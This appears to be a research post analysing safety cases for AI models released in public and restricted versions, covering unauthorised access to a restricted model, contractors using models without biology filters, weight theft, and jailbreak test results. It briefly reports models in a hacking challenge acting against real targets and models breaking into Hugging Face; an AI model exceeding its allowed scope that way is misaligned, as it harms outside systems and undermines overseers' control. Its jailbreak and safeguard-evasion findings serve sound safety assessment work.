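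There is little public evidence of vetted users deliberately misusing a restricted model. The misuse cases in Anthropic's September threat report (2026), which date from December 2025 to August 2026, all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. That is mildly reassuring about Mythos, but Anthropic published only some of its cases, and Mythos had far fewer users than the other models. Misuse by a security professional would also be hard to spot, because it looks like the work Anthropic approved.

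Accidents are better documented. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, including Mythos 5, with the usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately allowed. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 distinct actions against real targets, according to the blog rud.is (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic reported three other incidents in which models without cyber safeguards got into real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

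A government safety institute is about as trustworthy as a user can be. Vetting confirms an applicant's identity and checks that they have a good reason for access, and neither check would have prevented these accidents.

### The Mythos Preview incident

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration.

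The group got in partly because one member had access as a contractor for Anthropic. With that access, the members guessed where the model was hosted, using information about Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web reported that they met on a Discord channel devoted to unreleased AI models. They used Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

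Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that it affected Anthropic's core systems.

Anthropic's Risk Report in August probably gave a fuller account. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic received an outside tip in April and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They then used models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of those it gave access to Mythos Preview with no biology classifiers blocking requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

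The month, the contractors and the vendor all match Bloomberg's story, but The Next Web doesn't connect its account to Bloomberg's. If both describe the same incident, the 90 minutes is less impressive, because outsiders had been using the model for about two weeks before someone told Anthropic. If they describe separate incidents, two groups got access during the same month.

The incident suggests that a capable state could have used a similar route, but it is not evidence that one did. Lindner went further, telling Fortune that if a random Discord group could get access, China already had it.

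### The contractors with the biology filters off

The Risk Report also describes a larger gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor.

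So the version with the weakest biology protections that anyone outside the company had may, for a time, have been one that was not on any list of customer programmes. Someone choosing which version to test from the company's published access tiers would have missed it.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts picked at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

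That conclusion is probably right, but the review was weakest for red-teamers, the group where Anthropic thought an attacker was most likely to be. An attacker hired as a red-teamer would have had an excuse for asking dangerous questions, and their transcripts would have been among the 378. If the random 30 were drawn from those 378, the full set could still include about 35 bad transcripts, at the 95% confidence level, even though the sample had none.

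Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist. The Next Web adds that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so the lack of such stories about OpenAI is little evidence of how well its vendors screen people. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) had expected mistakes at least this bad and was more surprised that Anthropic disclosed them.

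### How well do the access controls work?

An identity check ties an account to a real person or company, but it doesn't show who is using the account a year later, and it may not record a fact that later matters, such as nationality. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic has since required government photo ID from individual applicants to its cyber programme. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants it turns away or how often a false identity gets through.

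Stronger logins, such as those that require a physical security key, protect against stolen passwords. They do much less against a stolen API key, because software uses the key without anyone logging in. OpenAI requires customers' software to connect to GPT-6 Cyber from approved network addresses, so a copied key would be useless elsewhere. This requirement would help less against an intruder working from inside an approved company's network.

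Logging has the best evidence both for and against it. On the contractor platforms, the setting that switched off the biology blocks also stopped Anthropic from recording flagged traffic, so nobody noticed for 11 months. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and could search them afterwards, but it could not have done so for a customer with zero data retention.

A ban on resale gives the developer grounds to close an account, but the developer first has to notice that somebody else is using it, perhaps from an unusual location or a sudden change in the kind of work. I know of no public figures on how often either company catches shared or resold access, or how long it takes.

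The developer can at least withdraw a model that runs on its own systems. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and announced the same day that it was shutting off both models. Some organisations kept access to Mythos Preview because the order didn't cover it. Constantin names the industrial security company Dragos as one of them. A developer that withdraws a dangerous version also has to check for older versions with similar abilities.

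### Theft of the weights

A developer can't withdraw stolen weights. The thief would also face no classifiers, monitoring or access rules, and could train away the model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

In its June system card, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biology abilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not put a number on that chance. It kept its existing security standard and said further protections were in development.

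Companies have little reason to exaggerate a weakness like this, so I take the admission seriously. Anthropic softened it by saying it did not think such states were making these attempts a priority, or that the risk of access was higher than for other models on the market. But states' priorities could change without Anthropic knowing, particularly as the models improve, and competitors' weights may be just as easy for a state to steal.

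The judgement was about biology, but the same weights contain the hacking ability, and Fable 5 runs on them too. Giving Mythos 5 to fewer customers therefore does little to prevent this kind of theft, because customers never receive the weights and Anthropic has to store and run them for the public version anyway.

OpenAI hasn't published a comparable estimate for Astra in its main safety documents, but it has described some of its precautions. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it encrypted the stored weights and isolated its internal work on the model more strictly. It also restricted network access and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen the systems used for that training.

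These measures are sensible, but outsiders can't tell how much they reduce the risk. Encryption, for example, makes a stolen file useless without the key, but a model normally has to be decrypted to run, so an attacker who controls the machines running it may still get a usable copy. No one appears to have publicly reported a theft of the weights of Mythos 5 or Astra. But a lack of reports is weaker evidence that no weights were stolen than that no account was leaked, because a state that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

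### Defeating the public safeguards

Some attempts to get past the public safeguards will probably succeed. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the safeguards were improving, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). The institute later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The security company Penligent says that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch.

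Fable 5 did better in the tests that Anthropic published at launch:

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
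| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None succeeded |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five seeking a universal one | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |

The public bounty produced by far the most attempts, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The participants attacked a different model with nearly the same safeguards. They spent around 1,000 hours in total, or roughly 36 seconds per attempt. They also couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, both of which a real attacker might do.

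I would put more weight on the institute's few days of testing. Its testers got answers to single harmful questions within hours, but could not reliably get Fable 5 through a long attack from start to finish. The institute called these results interim, thought that changes to its method might succeed, and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the testers took. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

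The clearest comparison between models comes from the automated attacker, which Anthropic ran on several of them. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, compared with 5% on Fable 5.

None of this shows whether a jailbroken Fable 5 is as dangerous as Mythos 5. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards and not to a lack of skill. A success therefore shows that a safeguard failed, but the attacker may have gained nothing that an older model couldn't provide. To measure the difference, a tester would have to run a test like the Firefox one on a jailbroken Fable 5 and compare the result with Mythos 5's 88.4%.

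### The Amazon report

The US government issued its June order three days after Fable 5's launch, following a dispute over this kind of evidence. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was narrow and that recalling models on such grounds would stop almost all new releases. It then tested other models. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

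This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers' results gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because someone who took the same method further might have got more out of the model. Anthropic did not think so, and described the behaviour as a borderline case that its classifiers block only as a precaution.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

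To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The first two scores come closest to measuring how closely a jailbreak makes the public version resemble the restricted one. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on added ability.

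### Later models

In June, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which may be a weaker claim. Anthropic's June example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that someone was already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, so a broad jailbreak that nobody had yet used might not count as "critical". Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks.

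In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement, but the tests can only include attacks that OpenAI already knows about or can generate.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be about 59%. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, two attempts would have given a higher chance than that. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. An attacker who gets past the model's refusals must still get past the classifiers. OpenAI can also restrict an account after suspicious requests, so the risk depends partly on how many attempts it allows before doing so.

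## If the least restricted version is dangerous, what must a safety case show for each version?

When a model proves dangerous without its safeguards, the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability to do harm. The developer can still argue that the safeguards keep that ability from people who would misuse it, but must make a separate argument for each version because the safeguards differ.

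According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. By the standard definition, a safety case covers "a given application in a given operating environment". Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights but not their operating environment, so a safety case for one does not cover the other.

### Inability and safeguards arguments

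In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. This inability argument claims that the system can't do something harmful "even absent any safeguards". The alternative, which they call control, claims that it can't do so with the existing safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides misuse safety cases in the same way.

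The template uses hacking as its example. The developer first lists the ways the model could raise the risk, each with a type of attacker, a method and a target, such as a non-expert looking for flaws in critical infrastructure. It focuses on the easiest attacks, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. It then chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack. To pass, the model must not raise the non-expert to the level of the next most skilled type of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Finally, the developer must show that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

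At each step, the developer also records "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. For example, a state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws and so draw out more capability than the testers did.

An inability argument is attractive because it can cover every version that has the same weights and needs few details about the users. For example, the sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) assumes widespread release to people who can ask the system anything.

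According to Goemans and colleagues, developers relied largely on inability arguments in 2024. Developers can no longer use these arguments for some threats from the strongest models of 2026. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people make known biological weapons.

### Why Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as dangerous

Anthropic's automated tests for known biological weapons gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.77 and 0.91, where the threshold was 0.80. It scored 0.56 on a set of virology questions where experts average 0.22. In a test of whether it could evade DNA suppliers' screening, it designed workable DNA for two of ten pathogens, and even the lower level of concern required all ten.

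Anthropic would assume that Mythos 5 had this level of ability unless it had compelling evidence against it, because it had not ruled out the ability for weaker models and experts who worked with Mythos 5 found it very useful. Another developer could have used the two misses to make an inability argument.

Anthropic then listed the protections it applied as a result, including classifiers, controls on who can be exempt from them, a bug bounty, fast responses to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. The classifiers mainly protect the public version. They don't restrict a vetted user whose account is exempt, so the exemptions need their own controls.

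Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how results from a test without safeguards can determine a model's level of protection. In an earlier trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%. Those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times as much, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set the threshold for stronger protections at 2.8 times, which neither model reached. But Opus 4 came close enough that Anthropic no longer felt comfortable ruling out the need for stronger protections, so it applied them to Opus 4 and kept the basic ones for Sonnet 4.

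### A safety case for safeguards, step by step

The most detailed public example of a safeguards argument is by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a developer whose assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer wants to show that releasing it adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, and makes three main claims:

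1. The only serious danger is that the assistant helps novices along one particular path to large-scale harm.
2. As long as the safeguards stay on and the developer follows its own procedures, the risk from that path stays below the limit.
3. The safeguards will stay on and keep working.

The second claim needs the most evidence. Experts write a set of harmful requests that cover the path, and a red team tries to get the protected assistant to answer them. The developer records how long each tester spends getting past the safeguards and how many useful answers they get. An answer scores 1 if it is as helpful as the helpful-only version's and 0 if it is useless.

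The testers should be better at this than a typical novice and have at least as many resources. The developer pays them for succeeding and doesn't give them shares, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

The developer tests account bans separately. In the main test, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. To work out how much time to add, it has a second team try to get around the identity checks and open new accounts.

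The developer then puts these times into an uplift model:

risk per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

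The safeguards enter through one more equation:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

An attacker with the unprotected model makes Q requests per day, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those requests. Suppose 100 requests would take 20 days with the unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 80. After 100 days, the attacker has the same chance of success as after 20 days without safeguards. The safeguards reduce the risk because many attackers would have given up by day 100.

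With the same model, a developer can use a test without safeguards to work out how strong the safeguards must be. In an invented example, novices make 50 attempts a year, and 0.1% of attempts succeed without AI. If the developer's limit is 0.05 extra successes a year, the success rate can rise to 0.2%.

| Success rate with the unprotected model | Extra successes a year | What the developer has to show |
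| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15% | 0.025 | The model is below the limit, so an inability argument is enough |
| 2% | 0.95 | Safeguards remove about 95% of the uplift |
| 4% | 1.95 | Safeguards remove about 97% of the uplift |

Safeguards that were good enough for the second model would be too weak for the third, even if nothing about them had changed.

The developer also has to keep testing after release, because many more people will be looking for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak and found that, with their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a month was fast enough.

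Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They assume, for instance, that AI changes the risk only by saving attackers time and that the number of attempts stays fixed. Goemans and colleagues stated their limit in words because they thought nobody could yet reliably measure risk against a numerical one, but Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model is usually better than none. The final figure is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, so the model is probably most useful for finding out which guesses the conclusion depends on.

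### Applying it to a trusted version

The attackers in this safety case have little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. They use a version with all its safeguards on.

One kind of safeguard that Clymer and colleagues list in an appendix is to give dangerous abilities only to verified groups, such as university virologists. This protects against the general public, who can't get the virologists' version, but it doesn't show that this version is safe. Each of the three claims has to change before the argument covers that version.

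The first claim can no longer cover only novices, because someone who misuses a trusted account may be an expert or may have stolen the account from one. This could matter a great deal because, in Anthropic's chemistry tests, Mythos 5 gave more help to people who already knew more.

The second claim needs a different measure of difficulty. An attacker using the public version may have to get past the safeguards for each request, while the main difficulty with a trusted account is getting the account. Suppose each answer from the public version takes two hours of jailbreaking, and getting a trusted account takes 200 hours. A project that needs 50 answers would take 100 hours on the public version, making it the easier route. A project that needs 300 answers would take 600 hours, so the trusted account would be much easier. A universal jailbreak would remove this difference, because the attacker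 would only have to find it once.

The developer needs a red team that tries to pass the vetting with a false identity or take over an approved account. The existing test of whether identity checks keep out banned users is a start, but those users only have to open another ordinary account rather than pass vetting.

Part of the evidence for the third claim is that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. But in a trusted access programme, the developer removes some of them itself, so it has to show that the relaxed settings reach only approved people and that it would notice if they reached anyone else.

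The one-month deadline may also be too long. Clymer and colleagues had in mind harms that take weeks of work, and say their approach is hard to justify where a few requests can do serious damage. Astra took about 41 hours to break into the official release of a browser. A safety case for a cyber version would have to show that the developer can detect a stolen account and shut it down within hours.

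Some of the work carries over. Versions with the same weights can share one measurement of what the model does without safeguards. What each version needs separately is a measurement of how hard it is for the wrong person to use it:

| Route to the model | Main protections | What the developer has to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public version | Refusals, classifiers, bans | Time needed to get useful answers despite the safeguards |
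| Trusted version | Vetting, account security, monitoring, remaining refusals | Time needed to get an account, and how long misuse goes unnoticed |
| Contractors' test platforms | Employers' screening, logging | Whether an attacker could get hired, and whether anyone reviews the logs |
| Stolen weights | Computer security | Which attackers could steal a working copy |

### Anthropic's attempt to cover every route

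Anthropic's February Risk Report comes closer than the academic examples to a safety case for several versions. Its standard is a "strong argument" that neither using any of the company's products nor stealing the weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

At the time, one large life-science company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the biology classifiers, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. Anthropic was also willing to offer Claude Gov without those classifiers to as many authorised users as it could serve on the US government's secret networks. It noted that millions of people hold the necessary clearances, though they would also need access to the networks. So the least restricted version for a given threat can have many possible users.

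Anthropic considered several ways an attacker could get lasting help with a biological weapon, including public and private jailbreaks, stolen weights and misuse of a trusted user's exemption. But it gave much better evidence for some than for others.

Anthropic had data on public jailbreaks. More than 100 hackers a month took part in its bug bounty, which paid up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had previously expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, but it had not learned of any in more than six months. It had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones found privately.

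For trusted users, it described vetting, monitoring and searches for leaked account keys, and called misuse "unlikely, though not implausible". It gave no figures for how often the vetting fails and withheld some details for public safety. Withholding those details is sensible if they would help an attacker, but outsiders then have to take this part of the argument largely on trust.

The report also left out the platforms where contractors worked without biology classifiers. Anthropic acknowledged this in August, according to The Next Web, and raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". The original argument could have been right about every version it examined and still been incomplete, so a safety case needs a full list of who can use the model and with which safeguards.

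### A worked comparison

The version with fewer safeguards doesn't always add more risk, because far fewer people have it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the public version has 200 million users, and one in a million wants to use it for serious harm. The safeguards fail for 1% of those people:

public version: 200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1% = 2 equipped attackers

The trusted version has 20,000 accounts, and someone steals or misuses one in 5,000. Assume the relevant safeguards are already off:

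trusted version: 20,000 × 1/5,000 = 4 equipped attackers

The trusted version is the bigger problem here, although it has one ten-thousandth as many users. If the public safeguards instead fail for 5% of would-be attackers, the public version equips 10 attackers and the trusted version still equips 4. The two versions equip the same number at a failure rate of 2%.

A tester who examined only the trusted version would learn what all these attackers could do with the model, but not which version most of them would use. A difference of a few percentage points in the failure rate would change the answer, and real estimates are nowhere near that precise. The rate of misuse among trusted users is even harder to estimate. Anthropic's September threat report includes only one case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that was illicit distillation.

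Counting attackers also treats them all as equally dangerous. If the people misusing trusted accounts are three times as likely to succeed, because they are more skilled or because the model works better without a jailbreak, those 4 are equivalent to 12 of the others. The trusted version would then be the riskier one again, even at the 5% failure rate. Anthropic's limited testing suggests that most jailbreaks make its models less capable, sometimes substantially.

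The same average failure rate can also describe very different risks. A 1% rate could mean that each of the 200 would-be attackers has an independent 1% chance of getting through, in which case more than six would rarely succeed. It could also mean a 1% chance that a universal jailbreak lets all 200 through at once. Both cases average two successful attackers, but the second is much worse for anyone who has to prepare for a disaster.

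The developer also has to add up the risk from all the versions. At the 5% rate, there are 14 equipped attackers in total. If the developer can accept at most 12, each version passes on its own but the release as a whole fails. Goemans and colleagues raise a similar problem, that acceptable risks from different kinds of harm could add up to an unacceptable one.

### Would this keep useful tools from defenders?

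If a developer judges a whole release by its most permissive version, a dangerous result could stop the release, and defenders would lose a tool they need. Attackers could keep using other companies' models or open-weight models.

Several researchers want defenders to have more access than the public. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for this in cybersecurity, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes privileged access to frontier models as one way to strengthen defences against biological threats. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of what biology models refuse, warns that refusing harmless requests hinders legitimate scientists.

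The benefit could be large enough to outweigh the added risk. Take the 10 public and 4 trusted attackers from the example, and suppose another 100 attackers use other tools. There would be 110 attackers without the trusted version and 114 with it. If all are equally dangerous, the trusted version reduces total harm as long as defenders use it to make every attack more than about 3.5% less likely to succeed. If the only attackers were the 14 using this model, defenders would have to make every attack about 29% less likely to succeed.

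This argument is most convincing for hacking, where one fix can protect against many attackers. It is less convincing for biological weapons. Anthropic said in its February report that it was hard to see how AI-assisted countermeasures could outweigh the risks there, though they might in cybersecurity.

A dangerous test result doesn't have to stop a release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers use these results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Some companies' policies list the safeguards required at each level, and others call for a second assessment with the safeguards in place. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and OpenAI released Astra after finding that the models had dangerous abilities.

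Goemans and colleagues leave benefits out of the safety case because they assume that someone has already weighed them in deciding how much risk is acceptable. A government could accept more risk from a version that protects hospitals than from one that mainly writes marketing copy, but the developer would still have to show that the hospital version stayed within its limit.

A test can change a release without stopping it, as happened with Anthropic's biology safeguards. In February, Anthropic worried that blocking every use relevant to new kinds of biological weapon would seriously hold back useful research, and it had not extended its classifiers that far. When Mythos 5 came close to the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic added classifiers for those uses to the public version and planned separate access for vetted scientists.

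The test can also show where to narrow a trusted version. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests research into limiting general-purpose models to particular defensive tasks, so that a security team's account would not help anyone design a weapon. *BioTIER* recommends refusing some biological content to nearly everyone and opening other content to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them, though even they would face limits on the most dangerous pathogens.

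These measures burden defenders. A large bank can handle a long application and strict security rules, but a small hospital's IT team may give up. The reply to the objection is therefore only partly satisfying, because demanding protections, like an outright ban, can leave defenders without access.

Sometimes no protection will be strong enough. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would require identity checks, logging and the power to withdraw access for the most capable systems, but it also sets a ceiling above which nobody should build or release a system. Below that ceiling, a failed safety case may rule out only one version. A developer that can't vet users well enough could cancel the version for trusted users and still release a well-protected public one.

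A developer that never expects a test to stop a release may also be tempted to change the limit. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its models may provide significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold.

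The new wording may describe the danger better, but thezvi expects companies to change or ignore a threshold whenever crossing it seems harmless to them. He also expects them to be cautious when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. He would still like companies to honour their thresholds when they think a crossing shouldn't count. For a model with several versions, companies would then have to set the acceptable risk for each version, and for all of them together, before seeing the test results.

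## Which version do company policies and laws require to be tested?

AI companies set their own limits on severe risk in published safety policies, and since 2025 the EU and several US states have added rules. Few of these policies and rules specify which version of a model a developer must test. OpenAI's policy and the EU's code of practice come closest, and both refer to a model with its refusals removed, which customers ordinarily can't use. It can also be unclear whether a rule applies to a model released only to vetted customers, because that depends on the meaning of words such as "deploy" and "publicly".

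### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under this policy, capability tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of the "deployment candidate", the model OpenAI is considering for release. Testers should use the most capable settings, the best tools available and "a version of the model that has a negligible rate of safety-based refusals". OpenAI adds that this may require a separate model, which in practice means a helpful-only version.

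That wording rules out measuring ability on the public version if its safeguards block the test. It often rules out a trusted-access version too, since Daybreak customers still get some refusals. But the refusal rate only has to be negligible on the tests themselves, so if the public version never refuses a set of questions about AI research, OpenAI can use it for them.

OpenAI's biology tests of Astra don fully match the passage, because for the lower threshold OpenAI tested the released model and counted refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper bound on the model's score. The framework allows an upper bound as a response to sandbagging, but doesn't mention using one for refusals.

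The tests should also reflect the access people will have. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, for example, its testers should fine-tune the model.

OpenAI's framework appears to cover a release to a few vetted companies, because it applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to "deploy externally", with no minimum number of users. The exception is a model whose risk is dealt with in an existing Safeguards Report. The framework also applies when OpenAI significantly changes the conditions under which people use an existing model, if the earlier reports no longer fit. OpenAI's examples are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant features. Relaxing the classifiers for vetted users isn't among the examples, but it could easily matter more than a new feature. Unclear cases go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders.

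OpenAI assesses safeguards separately for each deployment. A Safeguards Report has to explain how that deployment could lead to severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. For a public version, OpenAI can argue that malicious users won't get past the refusals, while for a trusted version it can rely on "trust-based access", the claim that the people it admits won't use the model for severe harm.

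OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, and their tests, from one deployment to the next. Reusing them makes sense for account monitoring that covers everyone, but it would be a mistake for a classifier that is on in one version and off in another.

At the Critical threshold, the framework requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never releases the model. Astra was the first model to which this applied. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had not yet released any version of the model, public or restricted, so it had to base its decision on the model itself.

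OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The existing text required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned training run was on hold and that many Astra workloads were still paused. Some Astra training continued under stricter security. Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on whether those new controls amounted to the missing standard, and the framework lets OpenAI decide that.

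### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't specify which version of a model to test. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability tests, and to share what it finds. It says it can't yet give much detail in advance about which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

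Anthropic's policy was more specific until February 2026, when the company rewrote it. The earlier edition required testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, and therefore to test models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training. An October 2024 update also required them to match the effort they expected from potential attackers. Neither rule is in the main text of the July 2026 edition.

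Anthropic's policy no longer requires it to test helpful-only models, but the company still used a helpful-only Mythos 5 for many of its biology tests in June.

A more detailed rule would not guarantee a good test either. After the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had not used basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought there was little risk that this had led it to underestimate its models.

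Anthropic's policy is less clear than OpenAI's about whether a vetted release counts. It requires Risk Reports to cover "all publicly deployed models" but doesn't define the phrase, which could mean every model that outside customers use or only those that anyone can sign up for.

The difference would matter most for a model like Mythos Preview, which had no public version. On the narrow reading, Anthropic would have to cover such a model only if the company also used it internally and found that it posed significantly greater risks than earlier models, either from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings or from the automation of research. Biological weapons aren't included, so the policy would not clearly require a new risk analysis if Anthropic gave a few hundred organisations a model that was much better at helping with such weapons.

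Anthropic hasn't used this gap. It published a risk assessment for Mythos Preview, and the policy lets it cover additional models voluntarily. The gap is smaller for Mythos 5, because any report on Fable 5 has to cover the same weights. But a report on Fable 5 alone could describe its classifiers and leave out the customers who use the same weights without them.

Other parts of the policy do refer to less restricted versions. Anthropic commits to maintaining "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". In October 2024 it had set a different standard for each kind of access. A version for general use had to pass intensive red-teaming, while a version for sufficiently trusted users needed access controls and monitoring.

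A bigger omission is that the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the area where Anthropic's public and restricted versions differ most. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. Anthropic handles cyberattack risk in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), this framework has a tiered system for evaluating models' abilities in cyber offence and several other areas.

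### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

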